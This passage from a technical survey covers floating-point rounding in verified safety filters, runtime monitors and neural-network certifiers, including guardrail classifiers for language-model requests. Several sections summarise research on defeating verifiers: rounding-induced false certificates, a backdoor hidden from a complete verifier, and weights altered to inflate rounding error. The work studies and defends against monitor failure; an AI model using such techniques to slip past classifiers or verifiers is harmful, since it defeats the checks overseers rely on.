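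Sargsyan's two-step counterexample uses particular 64-bit values close to α = 0.974, W₀ = 0.269, γ₁ = 0.453 and γ₂ = 0.547. The machine computes γ₁ + γ₂ as exactly 1, and at the second step the threshold exceeds the budget by 5.55 × 10^−17. A random search found more counterexamples, including some where the exact sum of the weights was at most 1.

An overspend this small would not noticeably change the number of false discoveries, but any violation invalidates the proof, as with the corridor robot.

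### A cap, a margin and a second proof

Sargsyan repaired the rule in two ways and proved both versions in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language. Its tool GNATprove tries to prove, before a program runs, that the program meets its stated conditions.

The first version caps spending by computing the threshold from the formula and then taking the smaller of that threshold and the remaining budget. The proof requires only that each weight lies between 0 and 1. The cap could make the program depart from the formula in the Lean theorem, so a counter records every step at which the cap changes the threshold.

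The second version has no cap but requires a margin. Let P(n) be the exact sum of the first n weights. For runs of up to 10,000 tests, the computed threshold never exceeds the computed budget if, for every n up to 10,000,

W₀(1 − P(n)) ≥ M, where M = 10,000 × 10,005 × 2^−38 ≈ 0.000364.

The left side is the part of the initial budget that the formula has not yet assigned to any test. The right side covers accumulated rounding error, which the proof shows can leave the computed budget at most T × 10,005 × 2^−38 below its exact value after T steps.

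In Sargsyan's configurations, the margin M fits within the budget that the tests leave unused. The standard weights shrink so slowly that the first 10,000 tests use only 38.4 percent of the initial budget. With W₀ = 0.005, that leaves 0.00308, or 8.5 times M. A layer designed to use the whole 0.005 within 10,000 tests would have to hold back about 7 percent of it. M is a worst-case figure, trillions of times larger than the overspend in the counterexample.

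The margin made the proof longer. GNATprove's provers had to verify 138 checks for the capped version and 532 for the version with a margin. For the longer proof, the program includes a parallel calculation in exact real arithmetic. The compiler deletes this calculation, so the finished program uses only ordinary floating point.

Whether a proof succeeds can also depend on how a formula is written. Sargsyan also verified a simpler budget process, in which a test spends γW out of a budget W. The remainder can be written as W − γW or as (1 − γ)W, and both versions stay non-negative in floating point. For W − γW, this is because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the computed γW cannot exceed W when γ is at most 1. Subtracting a floating-point number from one at least as large never gives a negative result.

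Verifying the subtraction requires this fact about rounding, however, and GNATprove left a check unproved even at a higher effort setting. It verified the product automatically, because that proof requires only that two non-negative numbers have a non-negative product. Sargsyan therefore used the product. Both programs were correct, so the failed check reflected a limit of the prover.

The Lean and SPARK proofs concern the same formula, but no machine-checked proof connects them. The weights come from logarithms, exponentials and square roots computed outside SPARK, and the program does not check at run time that the weights satisfy the margin condition. Sargsyan's experiments also used a separate Haskell program. The verified version reproduced that program's thresholds bit for bit over 200,000 steps, which is strong test evidence but not a proof.

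Invalid p-values were a much larger threat to the guarantee than rounding. The Lean theorem assumes that p-values are valid, so no proof about the budget's arithmetic would have revealed a faulty test. Sargsyan found that a test in an earlier version of the system, which treated overlapping data as independent, reported an effect in 37 percent of cases where none existed, compared with a nominal rate of 5 percent.

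### Checking each command with interval arithmetic

A SPARK proof covers every permitted input in advance, whereas Autenrieb and colleagues describe a check that a safety filter runs each time it issues a command. Their algorithm for finding the nearest permitted command is exact only over the real numbers, so they treat its floating-point output û as a candidate and use a separate calculation to decide whether to accept it.

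The second calculation uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that contains the exact value. After each operation, the machine rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. The filter computes a range for a·û − b and for the distance between each input and its limits. It accepts the candidate only if the lower end of every range is at least 0. An accepted command therefore satisfies the barrier condition exactly, even if the search that produced it made an error. The search no longer belongs to the trusted base, although the interval routine does.

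This test catches the error in the earlier 32-bit example, −2^24 − 1 + 2^24, where ordinary rounding gave 0 instead of −1 and let the command through. In interval arithmetic, subtracting 1 from −2^24 gives [−16,777,218, −16,777,216], whose ends are the two machine numbers on either side of the exact result. Adding 2^24 gives [−2, 0]. The lower end is negative, so the filter doesn't accept the command.

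The filter can also try to prove that no safe command exists. It sets each input to whichever limit makes a·u largest and computes a range for that maximum minus b. If the upper end is below 0, the problem is infeasible. Suppose in the example the first two inputs cannot go below 1 and the third cannot go above 1. The original command (1, 1, 1) then makes a·u largest, and the range is again [−2, 0]. The exact value is −1, so no safe command exists. But the upper end of the range is not below 0, so the filter cannot prove infeasibility either. Autenrieb and colleagues class such a case as unresolved.

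The filter should never accept a command when its safety check is unresolved. Autenrieb and colleagues suggest trying the command with the largest a·u, which may differ more from the proposed command but is the most likely to pass. If the first input in the example could drop to 0, this command would give −1 + 2^24 = 16,777,215, and the filter would accept it.

If that fails, the layer can repeat the calculation with more digits. In 64-bit arithmetic, the example comes to exactly −1, which proves infeasibility. Enough digits would settle any such case, because a, û and b are stored as finite binary fractions, so their products and sums are finite binary fractions too. If a controller reaches its deadline first, the layer should act as it would if no safe command existed and switch to a fallback that engineers have verified separately, such as the fixed recovery manoeuvre of the F-16 system.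 A permission gate that runs out of time should reject the call.

The layer should still record the two outcomes separately. Proved infeasibility means the actuators are too weak to satisfy the condition, while an unresolved case may only mean the arithmetic was too coarse.

Unresolved cases could be common, because a command that the filter has corrected usually has no margin. Autenrieb and colleagues ran their search on 2,560 random problems, 1,920 of which had a solution. In the worst of those, a·û fell short of b by 5.63 × 10^−12, measured in ordinary floating point, and an interval test would have refused the candidate. An engineer could avoid most such refusals by setting the search's target slightly above b while keeping b in the acceptance test. The filter would then change commands slightly more than necessary.

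The certificate applies only to the stored numbers. If a sensor misreports the vehicle's position, a and b are wrong, and the filter may accept an unsafe command.

### Carrying a proof down to executable code

Both of these approaches need someone to analyse the finite-precision program separately. A verified compilation chain starts with a rule proved over the real numbers and translates it into executable code, with a proof for each step.

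VeriPhy (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) starts from a model proved safe in KeYmaera X. Another tool first derives monitors from the proof. These are formulas that check whether the controller's decisions and the measured motion agree with the model. The formulas still use real arithmetic (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*), so VeriPhy converts them into a program in machine arithmetic. It compiles the program with CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, for processors such as x64 and ARM. The resulting program surrounds an unverified controller, checks and corrects the controller's actions, and raises a flag when the physical system departs from the model.

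Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on commercial robot hardware. Their chain of proofs spans three theorem provers, so an error in any of them could undermine the result. To reduce this risk, they verified the logic of one, KeYmaera X, in another, Isabelle/HOL. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, the team also built a verified checker for proofs exported from KeYmaera X. To make verified execution more robust, later work rebuilt the approach on constructive hybrid games, the logic in which Bohrer and Platzer had to weaken exact comparisons.

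HELIX shows in more detail what happens when the real numbers give way to floating point. Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues (2025), in *HELIX*, compiled a monitor that decides whether a robot may keep moving near an obstacle. The monitor calculates a required distance from the robot's speed v,

p(v) = a₂v² + a₁v + a₀,

and permits motion if p(v) < d, where d is the larger of the gaps to the obstacle along the two coordinate axes. The coefficients depend on the robot's acceleration and braking, the obstacle's top speed and the time between checks. For example, take a robot that accelerates at up to 1 metre per second squared, brakes at 2, and checks ten times a second for obstacles moving at up to 2 metres per second. The coefficients are then 0.25, 1.15 and 0.3075, so a robot moving at 4 metres per second needs a gap of more than 8.9075 metres.

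HELIX translates the formula through six languages, ending with LLVM IR, an intermediate language that standard compilers turn into machine code. A separate program generator, SPIRAL, finds ways to rearrange the calculation for speed. HELIX does not rely on SPIRAL being correct, because it proves in Coq that each rearrangement preserves the result. Up to the last step before LLVM IR, every version gives exactly the same answer over the real numbers. That step replaces real numbers with floating point, so exact agreement is no longer possible.

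Zaliva and colleagues therefore prove a one-sided property: whenever the exact monitor returns "unsafe", the compiled one does too. The compiled monitor may still stop the robot when the exact one would not.

To find the margin this requires, they extracted the complete arithmetic expression from the compiled program, which has no branches and so always performs the same operations. They then used Gappa, a tool that calculates guaranteed rounding bounds. The computed p(v) can be wrong by at most 2 × 10^−13 metres and the computed distance by at most 9.1 × 10^−13. The sum of the two bounds is 1.11 × 10^−12, so the compiled monitor permits motion only if

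d − p(v) > 1.11 × 10^−12.

The margin causes false alarms when the robot is just outside the unsafe zone. In effect, it adds a border 0.00111 nanometres wide around the zone, which is far less than the width of an atom and too small to affect any practical robot.

Coarser number formats need larger margins because rounding errors grow roughly in proportion to the unit roundoff. The same calculation would need a margin of about 0.6 millimetres in the 32-bit format and about 39 metres in bfloat16. A monitor with a 39-metre margin would be useless in a building, but it would still satisfy the safety theorem, as would a monitor that always stopped the robot. Zaliva and colleagues point out that no error bound is acceptable in every application, since a bound of 0.001 could refer to millimetres or kilometres.

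SPIRAL can also generate an unverified version of the monitor that tracks rounding errors as it runs. This version returns 1 for safe, 0 for unsafe, and −1 when it cannot reliably decide. As with the interval test, a controller that uses it needs a rule for handling −1.

HELIX's margin holds only if the robot and the obstacle have coordinates between −5,000 and 5,000 metres and the robot does not exceed 20 metres per second. Other software must also calculate the three coefficients with standard floating-point arithmetic, using exactly the stated formulas. The theorem covers the code only down to LLVM IR, so the final translation into machine code remains in the trusted base.

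The development takes about 80,000 lines of Coq, more than 40 percent of them for the step to LLVM IR. Most of this is reusable, but 3,390 lines concern this one monitor. A new application needs its own rounding analysis and some manual work to connect the proofs.

### Floating-point proofs in Lean

Several projects from 2026 make it possible to prove statements about floating-point arithmetic in Lean, the proof assistant Sargsyan used for the theorem over the real numbers. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that lets a developer define a neural network once and interpret the definition in several kinds of arithmetic. Real numbers are used for mathematical proofs, intervals give guaranteed bounds, and a bit-level model of the 32-bit format gives the results a standard-compliant processor should produce.

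George and colleagues proved that each core operation in the bit-level model equals the exact result rounded once. A developer can therefore derive a bound on the rounding error mathematically and apply it to the bit-level calculation. The theorem covers only calculations that stay finite, so it excludes overflow, infinities and NaN, the "not a number" value returned for an invalid operation such as 0/0.

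TorchLean's proof covers its bit-level model of arithmetic, but not the fast arithmetic that most users need. It treats Lean's built-in floating-point types and Nvidia's graphics libraries as external components, and developers must test or assume that these agree with the model. In one benchmark of 30 properties of image classifiers, TorchLean's checker established 6, while an external solver found bounds for 13. The checker ran on Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, so those 6 results also depend on a component outside the proof.

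*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) implements arithmetic for many number formats in software and proves that each certified implementation matches its specification on every input, including exceptional values. For standard binary formats, it also proves that the rounding error is at most half the gap between neighbouring numbers when the result is finite. Independent tests compared more than 102 million results with a reference program and found no differences.

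One of their examples shows why a proof has to specify the exact machine operations. In a custom format with 16 significant bits, take

(1 + 2^−9)(1 − 2^−9) − 1.

The exact value is −2^−18. A fused operation, which rounds only at the end, returns this value. If the machine rounds the product first, the product becomes 1 and the final result is 0. A safety test that requires a non-negative value would reject −2^−18 and accept 0.

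FloatLib also includes posits, an alternative to standard floating point in which the sign of a sum never depends on rounding. The posit standard includes a very wide accumulator, and FloatLib contains a proof that it can sum as many as 2^31 − 1 products of ordinary posits without rounding. Posit rounding never turns a non-zero value into zero, so the final conversion preserves the sign. The sum −2^24 − 1 + 2^24 would come to −1 in any order. A filter that stored its values as 32-bit posits would have no unresolved cases from rounding in this sum, but it would need hardware with posit support or slower software.

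The connection to ordinary hardware is still incomplete. Lean 4.34.0, the version FloatLib uses, has a logical model of its built-in floating-point types. George and colleagues proved that FloatLib's results agree with this model for addition and subtraction of finite numbers, and for square roots. These theorems relate functions inside Lean, so a developer who applies them to a running program must still trust Lean's compiler, its runtime and the processor's instructions.

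Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, apply TorchLean to GPU kernels, small programs that many threads on a graphics processor run in parallel. A language model wrote the kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for these processors, to match reference programs in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. The method translates each kernel and its reference program into Lean and requires a proof that they give the same 32-bit result for every input. A second tool, VerCors, checks that the threads access only permitted memory and do not interfere with each other.

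The models had up to five valid attempts at each of 30 problems. The results, from one run per model, were as follows.

| Model | Same result proved | Thread and memory safety proved | Both proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

Some of the rejected kernels would have passed a proof over the real numbers. One was meant to replace negative values with zero, and it tested whether the value was less than 0. Floating point has a negative zero, which is not less than 0, so the kernel returned it unchanged where the reference returned positive zero. The two zeros compare as equal, but dividing 1 by them gives opposite infinities.

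Another kernel used a CUDA function that ignores NaN to find the largest number in a row, while the reference passes NaN on. In a governance layer, this kind of fault could turn a failed calculation into a normal-looking score. GPT-5.6 Terra made this mistake in all five attempts, while Claude Opus 5 avoided it from the start.

Proving that a kernel and a reference program return equal results does not prove that either is accurate. If the reference returns 0 for −2^24 − 1 + 2^24 instead of −1, the kernel passes only if it also returns 0. To show that either program is safe, a developer would still need a rounding bound and a margin.

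The method also requires trusting several components, including the automated solver that handles many of the proofs and the translator from CUDA to Lean. The translator replaces parallel threads with a sequential program and assumes that the threads do not interfere. The method treats exponentials and similar functions as unknown functions, so a proof holds only if the reference and the kernel use the same implementation of each. They do when both run on the same device and call the same library routine, but a CPU and a GPU may compute exponentials slightly differently. Browne and colleagues describe one case in which GPT-5.6 Terra substituted a faster, approximate exponential. The proof failed, and the model went back to the standard function in the next round.

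## Experiments on verified neural networks run in floating point

A governance layer may itself contain a neural network. In a gate that screens requests to a language model, the network could be a classifier that scores each request as harmful or harmless. In a safety filter, it could be the barrier function, which engineers sometimes train instead of deriving by hand. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) is about verifying such trained barrier functions. The safety of a layer that contains a network depends on a property of that network. Most tools that prove such properties analyse the exact network, meaning the function that the stored weights would compute in real arithmetic.

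Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, apply this approach to guardrail classifiers, which detect harmful prompts. They verify only the last step, in which the classifier multiplies a list of numbers x_i by weights w_i, adds a constant b, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. They draw a box around the lists that known toxic prompts produce, with limits l_i and u_i for each number. The lowest sum anywhere in the box is

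z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.

If even this sum gives a score above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. To fit the box more tightly, they rotate it together with the weights, which they describe as algebraically identical to working without rotation. That is true over the real numbers, but a processor rounds both the rotation and the sum. In their tests on three classifiers, every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the classifier would miss, so there was no certificate that rounding could have invalidated. If a classifier passed with z_min barely above the threshold, its certificate would also need a bound on the rounding error.

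### Wrong verdicts from rounding

Most of the experiments concern adversarial robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of a given input. The robustness of a control envelope is a different property, which requires only that some allowed action stays safe. A verifier certifies an image if it reports that the network is adversarially robust at that image.

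Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate the verdict of a complete verifier, which in theory always either proves a property or finds a counterexample. They trained two image classifiers and ran them with five common implementations of the same network arithmetic. They dimmed each test image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched nearby for an image that the implementation classified differently. They found one in 82 of 320 cases. On the CIFAR-10 dataset of small colour photographs, the search succeeded for 25 of 32 images with one fast algorithm on a graphics processor, and for 6 with another on the same processor. The networks were ordinary, but the images had been deliberately dimmed to leave almost no margin.

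In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) let the attacker design the network as well. The same verifier missed a backdoor they had added to a digit classifier. A very small change to the weights defeats this particular attack, but they expect that others exist. They worry that a developer could use such an attack to get official certification for an unsafe system.

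### The exact network and the deployed network

Some verifiers use interval arithmetic to protect their own calculations from rounding. Szász and colleagues, whose three-term sum appeared earlier, proved that interval methods in current use can be sound for the exact network but unsound for the deployed one. In their terms, a verifier is sound for the exact network if its bounds always contain the output that real arithmetic would give. It is sound for the deployed network if its bounds contain every output the network can give on the hardware and software that run it, where the order of additions may vary.

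The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 shows how this happens. Suppose the verifier adds 2^24 and −2^24 first. Each step is exact, so the interval is [1, 1], which contains the exact answer. A processor that works from left to right in the 32-bit format gets 0, which is outside the interval. A verifier that works from left to right in the 64-bit format also gets [1, 1], so its interval excludes the processor's result too.

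The interval contains the processor's answer if the verifier uses the same operations, order and format. At each step, rounding to the nearest number cannot give less than rounding down or more than rounding up, so the processor's result stays within the interval. But a verifier that doesn't know the order has too many possibilities to try, because even ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 different ways, and a neuron that takes a small image as input may add hundreds. Szász and colleagues argue that soundness for the deployed network is computationally much harder to achieve.

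To test existing verifiers, the researchers built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of additions. They ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11 percent in one environment and 0.11 percent in another. Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time, so the network was systematically wrong in the second environment.

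Every configuration gave wrong verdicts in the precision test and in the hardest order test. Szász and colleagues did not see the bad behaviour from that order test in any of the environments they tried, so neither users nor ordinary testing there would have found it. The verdicts were still wrong as claims about every permitted order, and a later software update could introduce an order that triggers the fault.

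The researchers built these networks to fail, so the experiment shows that failure is possible but not how often ordinary networks fail. The risk is greatest when a governance layer uses a network from a supplier with a reason to deceive the verifier. Zombori and colleagues point out that such a supplier may also control how the network runs, because the verifier checks only the network's structure.

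### Ordinary networks and altered ones

More direct evidence about ordinary networks comes from Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The certifiers in this study use a limit on how quickly a network's output can change. Let m(x) be the difference between the highest score for input x and the score of some competing class. A Lipschitz constant L for this difference is a number such that moving the input by a distance ε changes m by at most Lε. In exact arithmetic, the certifier can therefore certify x if

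m(x) > Lε

for every competing class. With L = 10 and ε = 0.3, for example, the winning score must lead by more than 3.

The constant L usually overstates the network's true sensitivity, so this check has slack that might have been enough to absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself.

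The slack did not always prevent false certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, a search found them for all three of the original image classifiers, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each. But they occurred only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, far below the classifiers' normal distances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 (with pixel values between 0 and 1). At the normal distances, a search of ordinary 8-bit images found none. That search was incomplete, so some may exist, but the result suggests that rounding rarely matters for small, normally trained classifiers at this precision.

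Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger while leaving the exact calculation almost unchanged. The altered MNIST network was 98.33 percent accurate, compared with 98.40 percent for the original. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3, but for 24 of them the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. In the altered versions of the other two networks, the search disproved 204 certificates (2.5 percent) and 370 (7.9 percent).

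A certifier that works only with the exact network cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals, because their Lipschitz constants are the same and their margins are nearly identical. Therefore, neither high accuracy nor a formally verified certifier rules out the problem.

### A certificate that includes rounding error

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the constant for the exact network and adds a separate bound on rounding error. Write m̂ for the score difference that the machine's outputs give. Let E_x limit the difference between m̂ and m at the original input x, and let E_ball limit it at every input within ε of x. For any such nearby input x′,

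m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball
≥ m(x) − Lε − E_ball
≥ m̂(x) − E_x − Lε − E_ball.

The first and last steps account for rounding, and the middle step uses the Lipschitz constant. The network's answer cannot change nearby if the final expression is positive for every competing class, which means that

m̂(x) > Lε + E_x + E_ball.

In the earlier example, error bounds of 0.02 and 0.03 would raise the required lead from 3 to 3.05.

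The certifier calculates the bounds layer by layer. If D_k is the largest possible error after layer k, then

D_k = α_k D_{k−1} + β_k, with D_0 = 0.

α_k limits how much the layer can magnify errors from earlier layers, and β_k accounts for the rounding errors the layer introduces. The certifier also checks that no calculation can overflow for any input within the given distance of the original.

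To bound the new errors, Murray uses a standard result about sums. Apart from a tiny allowance for numbers near zero, the error in a sum of n products is at most

γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1

times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the unit roundoff. This bound holds for any order of addition. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in the 32-bit format, it allows an error of about 6, so it covers both the exact answer, 1, and the computed answer, 0. The certifier can therefore allow for an unknown order without trying every possibility, but it has to assume a larger error than most orders produce. Murray's computer-checked proof covers only one sequential order, so the extension to other orders relies on the textbook result.

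The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified no inputs for the altered networks at the normal distances. It still certified most inputs for five of six normally trained networks. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Test data | Distance ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements |
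|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST ByClass (characters) | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST Balanced (characters) | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The last column uses measurements that a developer can make before deployment. The developer runs the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures how far the 32-bit values differ from the 64-bit values. The 64-bit run also has rounding errors, but their bound is much smaller, so the measurements can replace some of the worst-case estimates.

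Without these measurements, CIFAR-10 lost 27 percentage points, while EMNIST ByClass lost only 1.2 with the same hidden layers, so the size of the network was not the cause. The size of the input relative to ε matters more, because larger inputs produce larger rounding errors, while a smaller ε reduces the Lε term that the certifier already allows for. A typical CIFAR-10 image, treated as a vector, has length 207ε, compared with 35ε for EMNIST ByClass.

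The basic check takes between 2 and 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a setup calculation of up to a few minutes per network, so a governance layer could run it with each decision. Murray also compared the method with ERAN, an older verifier that can allow for floating-point execution. The new certifier with measurements kept at least 98.3 percent of its exact-arithmetic results on four of the five image and character networks, and 76.6 percent on the fifth, CIFAR-10. These figures count only images that the network also classified correctly. ERAN kept 99.6 percent on MNIST but between 1.3 and 70 percent on the others, even though the comparison counted only part of the 32-bit rounding error against it.

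In 16-bit arithmetic, however, neither tool certified anything. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, and the 16-bit unit roundoff is 2^−11. Multiplying the two gives 1.5, so the error bound is larger than the quantities it is supposed to limit. This is a serious restriction because specialised hardware often uses 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Some accelerators reduce the error by multiplying 16-bit numbers but adding the products in 32 bits, which Murray leaves to future work.

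The theorem also requires activation functions that introduce no rounding, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and a processor that follows standard rounding rules, including those for very small numbers. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, did not follow the rules for very small numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, because it replaced very small results with zero. Murray extended the theory to cover this behaviour, but without a computer-checked proof, and ran the experiments in separate code that followed the standard. The experiments tested only networks with dense layers, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

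The main proof is in Rocq and takes a few standard facts about matrix norms as axioms. Generative AI helped write it, and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, so it is part of the trusted base.

The network's answer can be wrong even when its certificate is valid. On HIGGS, the method certified 81.62 percent of inputs and the network classified 71.91 percent correctly, but 61.97 percent were both certified and correct. In a governance layer, a classifier could label a harmful request harmless, with a valid certificate that small changes to the request's numerical representation would not change that label.

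### Fixing the arithmetic

A developer can make the deployed network always add in one chosen order, so that a verifier can follow the same operations instead of allowing for every order. This is easier for a small network on a single processor than for a large one on parallel hardware. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that ONNX, the file format most verifiers read, does not record the order of operations. The software that runs the network may also merge layers or choose a different algorithm for the same layer. Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers specify which implementations their results cover.

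The program's source code contains more of this information than an ONNX file, so another option is to verify that code directly. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code in C, ranging from single functions to complete networks. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict for 11 percent of the examples and the wrong one for 3 percent, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They reached no verdict on most of the remaining examples.

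One of the examples, the SoftSign function x/(|x| + 1), can be checked by hand. In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x increases. In the 32-bit format, its value is 0.9375 at 15 but falls to about 0.93749994 at about 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the larger input gives a number halfway between two representable values, which the machine rounds up, making the denominator too large. A proof that relied on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the deployed function.

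With fixed-point or whole-number arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't affect the sum, because whole-number addition is exact unless the result overflows. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in absolute value, so a 32-bit accumulator can add 131,071 such products in any order without overflowing. The network still rounds when it converts the sum back to 8 bits, but a verifier can model that step exactly. Cordeiro and colleagues caution that this is only a partial remedy, and that verifying whole-number networks requires different methods from those in the mainstream tools.

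Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If every value entering a layer is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the hardware's total error is also at most E, and s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact answer. For example, if s₀s₁ = 0.01 and the error is at most 0.004, an exact sum of 0.37 might be computed as 0.374 or 0.366, and both round to 0.37.

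The bound E can be very loose, and the developer does not need to know the order of additions. Every implementation that stays within the bound gives the same output, so a proof about the exact network also applies to the deployed one. But restricting the weights and values to a coarse grid changes the function the network computes and may make it less accurate. A proof about the original network does not apply to the restricted one, so the developer has to verify the restricted network.

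## Proofs that relax the exact system model

A governance layer can calculate perfectly and still fail because its system model is wrong. Platzer illustrates this by imagining that bouncing-ball.kyx, a file with a proved model of a bouncing ball, is renamed car.kyx. The proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any car safer.

An exact model fixes the equations of motion, the constants in them, the relation between sensor readings and true values, the length of every delay, and what happens between control steps. Even with exact arithmetic, a small error in the model can make the corridor robot hit the wall. If the robot is 3 metres from the wall and T is half a second, its original rule, v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0, allows a speed of 6 metres per second, which takes it exactly to the wall. If one cycle lasts 0.51 seconds, the robot would travel 3.06 metres, 6 centimetres too far. If the sensor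 reports 3.02 metres, the rule allows 6.04 metres per second and the robot would overshoot by 2 centimetres. Wheels 1 percent larger than the model assumes would take it 3 centimetres too far.

Delays can matter more. Suppose the robot reaches the 3-metre mark at 10 metres per second, and its new command of 6 metres per second takes 0.1 seconds to take effect. In half a second it would travel 1 metre at the old speed and 2.4 metres at the new one, for a total of 3.4 metres when it has only 3. The robot obeys its rule in all of these cases.

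If an engineer doesn't know a constant in advance, the proof can leave it as a symbol. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, do this for a car that follows another, with a reaction time ρ. In the worst case, the follower accelerates at the maximum rate a for the whole reaction time and then brakes at only b_min, while the leader brakes at b_max from the start. With speeds v₁ for the follower and v₂ for the leader, the follower needs a gap of

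v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v₂²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. For example, let both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The gap is 40.4 metres for a reaction time of half a second and 56.5 metres for a full second. The theorem holds for any positive ρ, but a developer who enters half a second for a car that needs a full second lets it follow 16 metres too closely.

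### Between control steps

The robot's proof covers every moment of a cycle, but many other proofs cover only the instants at which the controller acts. A system can become unsafe between those instants, as the barrier-function filter for the vehicle approaching an obstacle shows. At two units from the obstacle and a speed of 1, the filter allowed an acceleration of 0.5. The filter's inequality held at that moment, but if the vehicle keeps accelerating at that rate, it leaves the safe set after about 0.83 units of time. After one unit of time, it is 0.75 units from the obstacle at a speed of 1.5. Full braking then needs 1.5²/2 = 1.125 units of distance, so a crash is inevitable.

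Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, treat the effect of an outdated command as a disturbance. Let e be the difference between the last sampled state and the current one. Suppose the controller's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, and each unit of input changes dh/dt by at most λ. Then a controller that would satisfy the barrier condition if it acted continuously still satisfies

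dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − Lλ‖e‖.

If the state changes at a rate of at most B, then ‖e‖ is at most BT. With α(h) = h, the barrier function cannot fall below −LλBT, because at that value the right-hand side is no longer negative. Doubling the sampling frequency halves this bound but never brings it to zero. In a cruise-control simulation that started at the edge of the safe set, Bahati and colleagues found violations regardless of the sampling frequency.

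They solve this by making the controller satisfy a stronger inequality at each sample, with enough margin to cover the worst error before the next sample. The vehicle then stays in the original safe set throughout, provided that L, λ and B are correct.

### ModelPlex

A layer can also check its model while the system runs. The ModelPlex method, which supplies VeriPhy's monitors, derives such a check from the safety proof. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to noisy sensors and imperfect motors.

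The process starts before deployment with an ordinary safety proof about the model and the invariant from that proof. For the robot, the invariant is p ≥ 0.

ModelPlex then states the condition under which the model could have produced two successive measurements:

⟨ctl; env⟩ (p = p⁺ and v = v⁺ and t = t⁺).

The angle brackets mean "after some possible execution", unlike the square brackets in a safety theorem. The execution starts from the old measured distance p. The plus signs mark the values measured at the end of the cycle, and t is the time since the cycle began.

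A theorem prover turns this into plain arithmetic. For the robot, the controller may pick any speed its rule allows, so v⁺ must satisfy the rule. The cycle may end at any time up to T. The equation of motion has the solution p − tv, so the new distance must equal p − t⁺v⁺. The result is

v⁺ ≥ 0 and p − Tv⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T and p⁺ = p − t⁺v⁺.

During operation, the monitor substitutes the measured numbers into the formula. Strauss and Mitsch describe this as finishing the proof at run time, since nobody can prove the formula before the measurements exist. If the formula is true, the model allows the step from the first state to the second. The original proof then shows that p⁺ ≥ 0, so the next cycle also starts in a state the proof covers.

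The conditions on v⁺ alone form a controller monitor, which the layer can evaluate before a command reaches the motors. If a command fails this check, the layer discards it and uses a fallback that the rule allows, such as v = 0. The complete formula is a model monitor, which includes the physical result of the command, so the layer can evaluate it only after the command has taken effect.

### Sensor noise and drift

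An exact equation makes the model monitor too strict to use. If the robot starts 3 metres from the wall and drives towards it at 4 metres per second for half a second, the monitor accepts only a reading of exactly 1 metre. A reading of 1.001 metres raises an alarm, and rounding alone could also trigger one.

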